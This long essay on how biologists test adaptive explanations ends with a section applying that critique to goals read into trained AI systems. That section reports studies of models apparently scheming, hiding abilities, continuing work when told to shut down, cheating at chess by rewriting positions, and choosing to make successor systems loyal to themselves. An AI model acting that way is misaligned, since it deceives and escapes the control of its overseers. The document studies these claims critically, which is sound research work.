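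Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan have proposed that helpful mutations are common but often do not stay helpful long enough to become fixed. The environment changes, a helpful mutation becomes harmful, and selection removes it. The mutations that become fixed can then look neutral, although selection was acting all the time.

The earlier example shows why this is possible. A mutation with a 1% advantage needs about 2,400 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If conditions reverse after 500 generations, selection will have turned a single copy into only about 150, out of 200,000 copies of the gene in the population, so the mutation will still be extremely rare when it becomes harmful. Researchers can test the idea by growing microbes in a constant medium and in one that keeps changing. If the idea is right, helpful mutations will arise in both but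 take over more often in the constant one.

If Zhang's group is right, a test that fails to reject neutral evolution does not rule out selection, which may have acted without leaving a lasting bias in the changes that biologists can count. Assuming neutrality at first, as Koonin advises, would still help biologists avoid inventing adaptations.

### Adaptive stories from genomes without selection

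Biologists also search whole genomes for genes that selection has recently favoured. When a helpful mutation spreads quickly, it carries along the stretch of DNA in which it arose, so most individuals end up with the same version of that stretch. Biologists call this a selective sweep. A scan lists regions that look like sweeps, and researchers look up what the genes there do. If the functions make sense for the species, researchers often take this as evidence that the scan worked.

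In 2012, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues tested this reasoning in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, using simulated genomes in which variants spread only by chance, not through selection. They created 100 data sets, each with 40 copies of the fruit fly's X chromosome. The simulated population had the history that researchers had inferred for flies in the Netherlands, including a recent, severe drop in numbers. Such a drop can leave patterns that are very hard to distinguish from those of a selective sweep.

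The researchers then analyzed the data as they would have analyzed data from real flies. With a widely used program, they scored the evidence for a sweep at 10,000 points along each chromosome and kept the highest 0.5%. They matched these points to the genes at the same positions on the real chromosome, which gave an average of 43 genes per data set. Every genome has a highest 0.5%, so this procedure will produce a list of genes whether or not selection has occurred.

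Another program checked whether the genes on each list shared functions more often than expected. It found at least one significant category in 77 of the 100 data sets, and more than ten in 16 of them. In the first data set, for example, genes involved in attaching cells to one another were overrepresented. Random lists of 50 genes produced a significant category only 34% of the time. The lists from the scans may have produced one more often because sweep-like patterns cover several neighbouring genes, which sometimes have related functions.

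When Pavlidis and colleagues ran the same analysis on real flies from North Carolina, they found nine significant categories. The simulated data sets had an average of about five, but many had more than nine. Finding a meaningful set of functions is therefore very weak evidence of selection, because it happens so often without any. This does not show that the real flies evolved without selection, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

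The result does not depend on the severe drop in numbers. *Where there is life there is wishful thinking* (2013), a post on a University of Lausanne doctoral school's blog, reports that 85% of data sets still had significant categories when the researchers simulated a milder drop. Using a different statistical signature to look for sweeps did not help much either. The researchers also wrote adaptive accounts of the three highest-scoring genes in the first data set. The student who wrote the post did not find these accounts very convincing as biology, but already knew they were false. Readers of an ordinary genome scan do not know whether the accounts they read are true.

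Researchers can still accept a story because it is plausible, even after a sophisticated statistical analysis, because they use the story to judge whether the statistics worked. A better check is to simulate a population with the same history evolving without selection, then run the whole procedure on it, including the search for functions shared by the genes it identifies. The results from the real genome are evidence of selection only to the extent that they differ from the simulated results.

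### From a gene to a reason

Statistical evidence that selection favoured a genetic variant still does not show why the variant was favoured. Barrett and Hoekstra (2011), in *Molecular spandrels*, warn that biologists often call a gene adaptive too soon, either because a variant of it affects a trait that is probably important or because the DNA has a pattern that selection could have produced. Neither shows that the variant raises fitness through that trait. A variant might change an animal's colour, for instance, but have spread because it also affected the immune system. The colour change would then be a by-product, or molecular spandrel.

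To show that a genetic variant is adaptive for a particular reason, biologists have to link it to a trait, link the trait to fitness, and identify what in the environment causes the difference in fitness. The deer mouse experiment is unusual because it tested nearly all of this in one study. It focused on *Agouti*, a gene that affects the yellow pigment in hair, and especially on a mutation that removes one amino acid from its protein.

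| Connection | Evidence from the deer mice | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The mutation goes with pale backs | It accounts for about 11% of the variation in brightness | Whether a neighbouring mutation is responsible |
| The mutation causes paler hair | Laboratory mice given the mutated gene were paler than mice given the normal one | Whether the effect is equally strong in wild mice |
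| Back colour affects survival | Paler mice survived better on pale soil and worse on dark soil | Whether birds caused the difference |
| The mutation affects survival | It became rarer in all three dark enclosures | Whether it helps on pale soil |

The researchers also worked out how the mutation makes hair paler. The normal protein attaches to another protein on the surface of pigment cells. The mutated protein attaches to it less strongly, and the mice that had the mutated protein produced less yellow pigment. This evidence makes coincidence a much less likely explanation for the connection between the mutation and the pale coat.

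In the dark enclosures, the mutation's frequency fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points from a starting level of about 26%. If 48 of 80 mice survive at random, the frequency will typically change by about 3 points in either direction, so a fall of nearly 7 points, averaged over three enclosures, is hard to attribute to chance alone.

The mutation is supposed to be an adaptation to pale soil, so it should have become more common in the pale enclosures. It did in two of the three, but the average change was less than half a percentage point. If only 24 of 80 mice survive, chance will typically change the frequency by about 6 percentage points, so a real advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. There is good evidence that pale backs help on pale soil, but the evidence that this mutation helps there is less direct.

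*Being Positive about Selection*, a 2006 article about studies of this kind, argues that although researchers cannot test every gene that a genome scan identifies, they should test at least some of the important ones by experiment, and that sequencing more individuals is not a substitute.

A similar problem arises with DNA that does something but has no known use. Genes for proteins make up only about 1.5% of the DNA in mammals, but cells make RNA copies of nearly all their DNA at least occasionally. Partly for this reason, the ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the active parts of the human genome, announced that 80% of the genome is functional. In *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, Koonin objects that selection preserves only about 6% to 9% of the DNA in mammals, judging by how much of it has stayed similar in different species. He estimates that at most 10% is functional.

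ENCODE counted DNA that is active in the cell, while Koonin counts DNA that selection has kept from changing. A stretch that cells copy by accident counts as active, but it would be a mistake to look for an advantage in copying it. Koonin's measure can miss DNA that became useful only recently, because selection has not had time to keep it similar across species, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the difference between 10% and 80%.

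### Why some bacteria stop collecting iron

Bacteria are easier to breed and alter than mice or birds, but harder to observe in their natural habitats. *Studying adaptation at the invisible scale* (Griffin and West, 2026) argues that biologists can still test adaptive explanations of cells and molecules. They distinguish between describing evolutionary change and explaining it. For example, tracking a mutation as it spreads through a population shows that it has become more common, but not what advantage it gives.

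Their best example is siderophores, molecules that bacteria release to collect iron from outside the cell. A bacterium takes the siderophore back in through a special receptor, but any neighbour with the right receptor can take it in too. Otto Cordero and colleagues studied marine *Vibrio* bacteria, which gather on particles of different sizes, and found that those on large particles were more likely to have lost the ability to make siderophores.

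One explanation is that these bacteria cheat. On a large particle, they have many neighbours that make siderophores, so they can get iron without using resources to make their own. Another explanation is that bacteria on large particles need fewer siderophores, and the genes for making them have decayed through disuse. If siderophores had become useless, the receptors should have decayed too, but a cheat still needs its receptor. The bacteria still had working receptors, as expected if they cheat.

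This evidence would be weaker if the bacteria had lost their siderophores so recently that the receptors had not had time to decay. Studies of another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, help answer that objection. Researchers found bacteria that did not make a particular siderophore only in patients who also carried bacteria that did. Mutations began to appear in the receptor genes only after all the bacteria that made the siderophore had disappeared from a patient, leaving none of it to steal.

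A laboratory experiment could show more directly whether cheats outcompete the bacteria that make siderophores. But Griffin and West warn that a strain that wins in a test tube may not win in a lung or the sea. Test tubes usually contain plenty of food and only one or two strains, and the bacteria did not evolve there. Field experiments like those on widowbirds and mice partly avoid this problem.

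Griffin and West think that generating and testing hypotheses protects biologists from just-so stories. They also claim that only the theory of adaptation can explain why a trait exists and why it varies between species. That claim is too strong if, as Koonin argues, animals keep most of their introns only because selection is too weak to remove them. The siderophore studies are convincing because the researchers compared cheating with an explanation in which losing siderophore production had no such advantage.

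DNA from wild bacteria can also help show whether a trait evolved because it benefits relatives. If bacteria release a useful molecule among neighbours that are not all close relatives, some of the benefit goes to bacteria without the gene for it. Selection on that gene is then weaker than on a gene that benefits only the cell carrying it. Harmful mutations in the cooperative gene should last longer and become fixed more often, so the gene should vary more both within and between species. Researchers have found this pattern in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Bacillus subtilis*. But selection is also weaker on genes that bacteria seldom use, so a fair test has to compare the two kinds of gene when they are used about equally often.

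## Can adaptationism as a whole be tested?

The experiments and comparisons described so far each concern one trait or a few related ones. Andersson's experiment showed that female widowbirds prefer long tails, but not how many other traits selection has shaped, in widowbirds or in living things generally. A biologist could accept all these results and still think that most traits have other causes. Testing adaptationism itself requires a general claim, and biologists have meant several different things by the word.

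### Three claims with one name

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separated three views that both sides had tended to mix together.

| Kind of adaptationism | What it claims | How one could assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is by far the most powerful cause of evolution, and few limits on variation hold it back | Study how traits evolved |
| Explanatory | The apparent design of organisms is the most important question in biology, and selection answers it | Argue about which questions matter, and check that selection does answer this one |
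| Methodological | Biologists do best to look for adaptation and good design | Compare the results of this method with those of others |

None of these views implies another. Suppose Kimura's neutral theory is right and selection explains only 1% of the changes in DNA. That would refute empirical adaptationism about molecules, but not necessarily Richard Dawkins's view. His *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) presents apparent design as biology's great problem, and selection would still solve that problem if the 1% included the changes that built eyes and wings. Dawkins allowed that other causes may matter a good deal, but only in "the boring parts of evolution".

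George Williams may have accepted the empirical view and rejected the methodological one. He favoured explanations by selection, but he called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they have to. Conversely, a biologist who thinks selection is often weak may still begin with an optimality model, because the gap between the best trait and the real one can reveal what held selection back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most adaptationists accept all three views, while many others, including Mayr, accept the explanatory and methodological views but reject the empirical one.

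Gould and Lewontin's charge applies to two of the three views. They criticize the method when they complain about replacing one adaptive story with another, and they contradict the empirical view when they claim that constraints matter more than selection. Godfrey-Smith adds that they also wanted to weaken a common argument for the method, that biologists should start with selection because it is usually the best bet. None of this affects the explanatory view, that apparent design is the most important question. Dawkins and Daniel Dennett can therefore concede much of what the critics say, though they do not always keep to that view. When Dennett writes that biologists baffled by bad design have repeatedly underestimated nature's ingenuity, he is claiming something about how much selection has shaped, so he has to answer the critics.

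No experiment could show that apparent design is the most important question in biology. Toenails have an evolutionary history just as eyes do, and our greater interest in eyes may only reflect something about us. Kimura thought his theory needed only to be true to be valuable. Dawkins and Dennett reply that apparent design was once the best reason to believe in a creator, so explaining it supports a whole scientific view of the world. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this makes selection especially important to philosophy, though it doesn't make selection any stronger in the evolution of toenails or eyes.

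### Forty or fifty traits

In 1994 Orzack and Sober proposed a test of the empirical view. They distinguished three claims about a trait. The first is that selection played some part in its evolution, and the second is that selection was an important cause. The third and strongest is that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative that would not require redesigning the organism. They defined adaptationism as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the level of molecules.

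To test adaptationism for one trait, a biologist compares two models. The first, an optimality model, includes selection as the only evolutionary cause. The second adds causes such as drift or limits set by genetics and development. If the added causes hardly improve the predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation, though other causes may still be at work. Drift, for example, affects every real population, but its effect in a large one may be too small to matter.

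Orzack and Sober set two further conditions. The optimality model has to predict the right quantity, so if it predicts 21% sons and the wasps produce 12%, it fails even though it correctly predicted fewer sons than daughters. It also has to fit different individuals equally well, because an average can match the prediction even when few individual females do.

Biologists would then count how many traits passed. Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 well-designed studies might be enough, and that if 45 of 50 traits passed, one could conclude adaptationism is correct. They hoped this would be done within about ten years. But after an extensive literature search, they found only four studies that made the required checks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reported in 2010. All four were about wasps, two on how digger wasps nest and two on sex ratios in *Nasonia*. Zhang (2022) notes in *Empirical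 adaptationism revisited* that nobody had carried out the full test 28 years after it was proposed.

Zhang also complains that Orzack and Sober gave no statistical reason for choosing 40 or 50. The number seems reasonable, though. If 45 out of 50 randomly chosen traits passed, the true share would very probably be between 78% and 97%, easily enough to count as "most". It is harder to say what passing would mean, or how anyone could choose traits at random.

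### What a successful model would show

Judging models by fit alone favours those with more causes. In a later essay on adaptationism, Godfrey-Smith and Jon Wilkins point out that the fuller model can never fit the data worse than the simpler one, because it includes everything in it. Even a useless addition will usually improve the fit a little by matching chance variation in the data. Statisticians therefore penalise a model for each extra adjustable quantity, but they disagree about the size of the penalty.

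Suppose the fuller model has two extra adjustable quantities and the biologist has 100 observations. Under a common rule, the Akaike information criterion, the biologist should choose the fuller model if it makes the data more than about 7 times as probable as the simpler one does. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the threshold is 100 times. If the fuller model makes the data 20 times as probable, selection alone fails by the first rule and passes by the second, so a trait's result could depend on a choice that has nothing to do with biology.

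The philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher raised a different problem in 1996. The success of a model that includes only selection is weak evidence for adaptationism if an equally simple model without selection does as well. Mammals, for example, have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, as selection for equal investment in the two sexes would predict. But about half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so a model of sperm production alone predicts the same ratio. Godfrey-Smith therefore suggests comparing models of similar complexity. One might describe selection in detail, another drift, and another the laws of growth. Empirical adaptationism would be right if the selection model usually fitted best.

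Brandon and Rausher also objected to using optimality models in the test at all, because whether a trait is locally optimal and whether selection was important are separate questions. Sickle-cell disease is an example. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell mutation are more resistant to malaria, while those who inherit two copies become seriously ill. Suppose that malaria lowers the fitness of people without the mutation by 10%, and that everyone with two copies dies before having children. Selection will then hold the mutation at a frequency of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. At that frequency, 83% of people are born without it, 17% with one copy and 0.8% with two. Only those with one copy are of the fittest type, so an optimality model that predicts this type for everyone fails badly, even though selection is very important.

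Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins use sickle-cell disease to argue that the importance of selection depends on how closely one looks. From one generation to the next, inheritance keeps undoing the adaptation by producing children with no copies of the sickle-cell allele or two. Over a longer period that includes the origin of the mutation, the population has evolved a partial defence against malaria. Among all the kinds of body that might have evolved, most have never existed, and history and development may explain more than selection does about which ones have. These conclusions are compatible, but anyone making a single count of adaptationism's successes and failures would first have to decide how closely to look at each trait.

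### Causes that work together

Orzack and Sober ask whether selection is the only important cause of most traits. Many biologists make the weaker claim that it is the most important one. Zhang argues that this weaker claim often cannot be tested, even with perfect information, because the contributions of selection and other causes cannot be separated. We can measure each person's contribution when two people push a cart in the same direction, because their forces add up, but we cannot say whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area.

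Selection and drift can combine in a similar way. Suppose a population has three versions of a trait, and the fittest disappears by chance while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second fittest, which probably would not have spread without selection and would have lost to the fittest if chance had not removed it. Such accidents are common, since about 98% of new mutations with a 1% advantage disappear. Zhang finds the same difficulty in Wright's theory, where drift carries a group through less fit forms and selection then improves it. It also arises when one gene has both a helpful and a harmful effect, and selection for the helpful effect spreads both.

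Orzack and Sober's test avoids dividing the credit, but its result can depend on how far back the biologist starts. Selection alone explains what happened if she starts after the fittest version disappeared, but not if she starts earlier. Brandon and Rausher would start when all the relevant versions exist. Zhang objects that the tests would then cover very different lengths of time. In 2003, researchers found that some cells in a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, so a test would have to go back only to about that year. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have begun adapting its vision to dim blue light 200 million years ago. Zhang thinks it makes little sense to count these as one result each. But Orzack and Sober's claim is about most traits, not most of evolutionary time, so counting each trait once seems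 right.

The lack of a representative sample is a more serious problem. One can estimate the share of red beads in a box by mixing them and drawing some at random. Traits cannot be sampled this way, because biologists would first have to decide whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many, and whether a chin is a trait at all. Many features could not be drawn because nobody has yet identified them as traits. Using only traits that biologists have already studied would not help, because the result would partly reflect what they like to study and what funders pay for. The four wasp studies are an extreme example of this bias.

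Zhang concludes that biologists should drop the general question and ask how the different causes interact. He also doubts that an answer to the general question would have any scientific value, because the share of traits that are adaptations cannot explain why any particular trait evolved. His doubt goes too far, because a biologist judging an unfamiliar trait needs some idea of how likely it is to be an adaptation before she looks at the evidence. But a figure for similar traits would be more useful to her than one for all of life. If she were studying the sex ratio of a small wasp, for example, she would learn more from past studies of sex ratios in other small wasps.

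Narrower questions also make it easier to say what should be counted. Godfrey-Smith suggests asking when a species resembles its close relatives and when it resembles distant species that live as it does. Whales, for example, have an outward shape more like a shark's, but they breathe with lungs and suckle their young like hippos, which are their closer relatives. Biologists could count how often way of life predicts body shape better than ancestry does, without deciding whether selection is the most important cause of evolution.

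### Does every version rest on one judgement?

Novick sees a more basic problem with these tests. She argues that empirical and methodological adaptationism both depend on explanatory adaptationism, because they become general claims about evolution only if one has already decided that adaptation is the big question.

Her argument relies on the ambiguity of questions such as "why does the giraffe have a long neck?" One meaning is why giraffes have long necks rather than the shorter ones some of their ancestors had, and selection may fully explain that. Another is why the neck consists of seven very long bones rather than a larger number of short ones. Nearly all mammals have seven neck bones, so the answer probably has more to do with how mammals develop. An optimality model compares only the variants it includes and cannot explain why others never arose.

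Novick argues that adaptationists can make one of two claims. The first is that selection explains why one available variant replaced the others. This is a claim about nature that biologists can test, but a structuralist, who explains organisms mainly by laws of form and development, could also accept it. The second is that selection therefore explains the trait itself. Adaptationists who say this treat the question that selection answers as the real one and the rest as background, which is a judgement about importance.

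She makes a similar argument about method. Looking for adaptation may be a good way to find adaptations, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution in general only if finding adaptations is the main aim. Her best example is Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin. He said that all their alternatives to immediate adaptation ultimately depend on natural selection, and so belong to a properly conducted adaptationist programme. Selection is involved in most of them. For example, when selection for a larger body also enlarges the brain, selection starts the process. But an explanation of why the brain grew has to include the connection between brain and body growth. Mayr counts this as an explanation by adaptation because adaptation is what he wants to explain.

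Novick accepts Godfrey-Smith's claim that the three views are logically independent, but she denies that anyone can justify the bold forms of the empirical and methodological views without the explanatory one. They disagree partly about what "adaptationism" means, because Novick applies the word only to views that exclude rivals such as structuralism. Suppose 45 of 50 traits passed Orzack and Sober's test. A biologist who cared only about reconstructing the tree of life could accept the result, and Godfrey-Smith would call her an empirical adaptationist. Novick would say the biologist had accepted a modest claim about selection.

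Novick's argument is more convincing against Orzack and Sober than against Godfrey-Smith's definition. Orzack and Sober's test allows constraints to determine which variants are available, so a trait can pass even when development has ruled out nearly every other variant. Godfrey-Smith's definition includes the claim that there are few constraints on variation. A structuralist would have to reject that claim, and biologists can investigate it by breeding animals and seeing which variants appear. "Few" is too vague for a decisive test, but the dispute would be about nature rather than which questions matter.

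### "What is it for?" and "what accounts for it?"

In *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, Lloyd (2015) sets out in full her objection to starting with the question of what a trait's function is. She argues that if the first answer fails, researchers who start there will look for another function, with no point at which to stop. She proposes asking instead which evolutionary factors account for the trait. The answer could then be a function, a by-product, a genetic link with another trait, an inheritance from distant ancestors, or several of these together.

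Lloyd does not object to considering adaptation first, but she would begin by asking whether the trait has a function, to which the answer may be no. She criticises Paul Andrews and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that confidence in a by-product explanation should increase only after researchers have considered and rejected the plausible adaptive ones. That would make sense if the only possible evidence for a by-product were evidence against adaptation, but there can be other evidence.

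Their rule leaves out evidence that directly supports a by-product explanation. Suppose exactly one of four explanations is right. Three are adaptive, with a probability of 20% each, and the fourth is that the trait is a by-product, with a probability of 40%. Refuting one adaptive explanation raises the by-product explanation to 50%, but it also raises each of the remaining adaptive ones to 25%. Suppose instead that researchers find something in the embryo that is six times as likely if the trait is a by-product as under any of the adaptive explanations. This raises the by-product explanation to 80% without refuting any of the others.

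Novick cites Lloyd in support of her argument because Lloyd's question treats adaptation as one possible answer among several, not as the main thing to explain. But much of Lloyd's criticism does not depend on this view of adaptation. Even someone who thinks adaptation is the most important subject in biology has reason to avoid a method that mistakes by-products for adaptations. Pavlidis and colleagues found shared functions among genes in most of the genomes they simulated without selection, which shows a fault in the procedure regardless of what one finds interesting about genomes.

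The philosopher William Bausman objects that Lloyd's criticism of methodological adaptationism misrepresents the question its followers ask. In his view, they look for the effects of selection on traits. Research on fig wasps gives him some support, because looking for the best sex ratio did not prevent biologists from considering larval deaths and a simple habit of laying sons first. But research on female orgasm supports Lloyd, because some researchers treated the by-product explanation as a fallback even though it had evidence of its own.

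Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. Historians could compare the two questions by collecting traits that biologists now agree are by-products and measuring how long researchers who began with each question took to identify them as such. They would also need to include traits now accepted as adaptations, because a question that helps researchers recognise by-products quickly might also lead them to dismiss real functions quickly.

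## Does the same charge hold against goals read into trained networks?

Lloyd wanted biologists to ask what accounts for a trait before asking what it is for. Researchers face the same choice when they explain what a trained neural network does. A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose a way to score the output, and a training procedure runs the network repeatedly, each time changing the weights slightly in a direction that should improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the network does, such as points in a game. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and are then trained further to give the answers the developers prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,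 stress that nobody writes a blueprint for how the finished network performs its task. Attributing a goal to a network means explaining its behaviour by an aim it pursues, which researchers usually have to infer from the behaviour itself.

### Hospitable birds and talking chimpanzees

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, applied the phrase "just-so stories" to explanations of networks in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She recalls that Europeans once thought a bird raising a cuckoo chick was showing Christian hospitality, and says we can see that the bird is being tricked only if we know the history of the cuckoo's habit. She uses "interpretability creationism" to mean explaining a finished network without looking at how it developed during training. Some of the network's features may be leftovers from early training, like the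 human tailbone, or side effects that do nothing.

In one of Saphra's examples, researchers find that a language model encodes grammatically linked words in similar ways, and may conclude that it has learned how phrases nest inside sentences. But the words in "football match" may have similar codes only because they often occur together. Researchers can look at earlier stages of training to help them choose between these explanations. Some models learn short-range connections first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases. This makes Saphra more confident that those models use the nested structure.

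Saphra writes mostly about features inside networks, and she objects to explanations that ignore development. An explanation can ignore development and still pass a hard test, and she partly accepts this. She allows that some simple claims need no developmental history, and that claims about causes need experiments as well as observation.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute deal with goals more directly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They examine claims that language models are "scheming", or "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and compare the research behind them with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She may have invented a compound word, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Her trainers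 had no estimate of how often such pairs would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, but when he recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and analysed the signs statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim begged repeatedly for an orange, as one would expect from an animal that keeps signing until it gets a treat. Terrace published his results in 1979, the same year as Gould and Lewontin's paper, and funding for the research collapsed.

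Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in the research on scheming. In one study, experimenters told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The experimenters took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but we would also expect it if models usually follow instructions. In other studies, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. The model sometimes kept working, which the researchers described as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless test with the same structure, in which the model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If models waver just as much in that test, we do not need a wish to survive to explain their behavior in the shutdown studies.

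They do not dismiss the danger. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's model o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. They object only that the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, when the model may just have played badly. Like Gould and Lewontin, though, they mostly propose rival explanations without testing them. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI systems improve quickly. Nim's failure is still good evidence about chimpanzees, but a result about the models of mid-2025 may not hold for later ones.

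### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on mistaken goal attributions used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether AI agents could cope with levels they had not practised on. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Since the coin is always at the far right, an agent that simply headed right would play the same way, and earn the same reward, as one that was after the coin. An agent that plays well on new levels could therefore seem to be after the coin when it is only heading right.

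Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two explanations by moving the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing else. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

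An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up by accident if it lies on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score does not by itself show that it was usually pursuing the coin. The difference of 3.6 points is too large to be luck over so many levels, but the trained agent may have gained it just by surviving longer. It also left behind coins that it could have reached. When the researchers retrained an agent to pursue the coin, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. They used their company's proprietary method, which the paper promotes, but the comparison with the random program does not depend on it.

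Small changes in training changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better at collecting it elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

"Heading right" also had an alternative, because the coin always lay beside a wall and the agent might have learned to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the agent has one part that chooses moves and another that estimates how much reward is still to come. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and it made no clear difference whether a coin was visible. The agent's moves therefore suggest that its goal was to go right,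 while the estimates suggest that its goal was to reach the wall.

Perhaps the agent has no goal at all, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell, which compares two probabilities of a route τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability that something with a goal would take this route, averaged over the possible goals R, each weighted by its prior probability η(R). The second is the same average over "devices" d, fixed rules for reacting to observations. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of a goal when routes led straight to where the target used to be, and 7% when they began with random wandering.

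This is the kind of null model that Pavlidis and colleagues used for genomes. But the researchers generated the test routes themselves rather than taking them from trained networks, and each device could react only to the square in front of it. They did not apply the method to CoinRun, and they admit that it soon becomes impractical in complex environments. "Move right and avoid obstacles" could describe a goal or a habit, so the CoinRun experiment is stronger evidence against "get the coin" than for any other goal.

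Low reward might also mean that an agent is incompetent in the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for this by also scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal, which played no part in their training. Agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills.

Ambiguous examples can mislead language models too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gave a model pairs of numbers with one number picked out, such as 2 from [2, 5] and 4 from [4, 3]. The rule could be "pick the first number" or "pick the even number". On new pairs, the model never followed the even-number rule, which is a mistake only if that was the intended rule. When the examples also included picking 4 from [3, 4], which rules out "pick the first number", the model followed the even-number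 rule 94% of the time. Because the ambiguity was in the prompt and not in training, this shows how a model chooses between rules, not that it acquired the wrong goal.

A similar ambiguity could arise in training a model to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that a system rewarded for answers an evaluator approves may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts rather than to be honest. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because honest answers and approved answers are then the same. The argument shows that this can happen but not how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the coin experiment to illustrate how AI systems can acquire goals their developers did not intend.

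### How far the comparison with adaptation goes

Neither Saphra nor Summerfield and colleagues build on Gould and Lewontin's paper. The following table extends their comparisons and is not something they propose.

| In evolution | In a trained network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Behaviour | The agent runs to the right |
| Adaptive explanation | Goal attribution | "It is after the coin" |
| By-product | Side effect of the data or the network's structure | A feature left over from early training |
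| Past fitness | Reward in training | 10 points for the coin |

Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies when someone accepts a goal only because it would explain a behaviour. "It is after the coin" and "it heads right" both fitted everything the agent did in training, and more levels of the same kind could never have shown which was correct.

But an adaptive explanation is about the past, whereas a goal is supposed to guide the network now and help predict what it will do next. In CoinRun, the agent runs right because doing so led to the coin during training and the coin earned a reward. That corresponds to a correct adaptive explanation, yet the agent does not pursue the coin. Training built the running for an effect it often no longer has, so the behaviour resembles the white coat of a polar bear in a zoo more than a spandrel.

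Kim makes a related point about brains, that an adaptive process is not the same as a goal. Langosco and colleagues give the example of humans. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Even if we know exactly what training rewarded, we cannot assume the network pursues it.

*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* argues that training a language model is a form of evolution, not learning. Saphra says only that training and evolution have much in common. One difference is that natural selection acts on variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, while the usual training procedure calculates which small changes to a network should improve its score. But a change that improves the score can still have side effects, so this difference does not rule out by-products.

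### Training can be recorded and repeated

Biologists have to infer what selection favoured among the ancestors of giraffes, whereas developers have a record of what they rewarded and can save copies of a network at every stage of training. Saphra recommends examining these copies and gives an example from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random starting points and found that they fell into clusters that handled new text differently. She suspected that networks became trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might have been just an earlier stage that slower networks had yet to leave. The saved copies showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

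Such records can also encourage storytelling. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives a language model samples of another model's answers from successive stages of training and asks it to identify a set number of objectives that the training seems to have promoted. A model asked for five objectives will tend to list five, just as every genome has a highest-scoring 0.5%, so each objective is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

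Repeating the training with one thing changed is a better way to find causes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI. They described situations to the models and offered two actions, one acceptable to the developers and one "misaligned", such as making a successor system loyal to the model. The AI documents they added covered situations like those in one set of questions, and they held back a second set to test whether the effects generalized.

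| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

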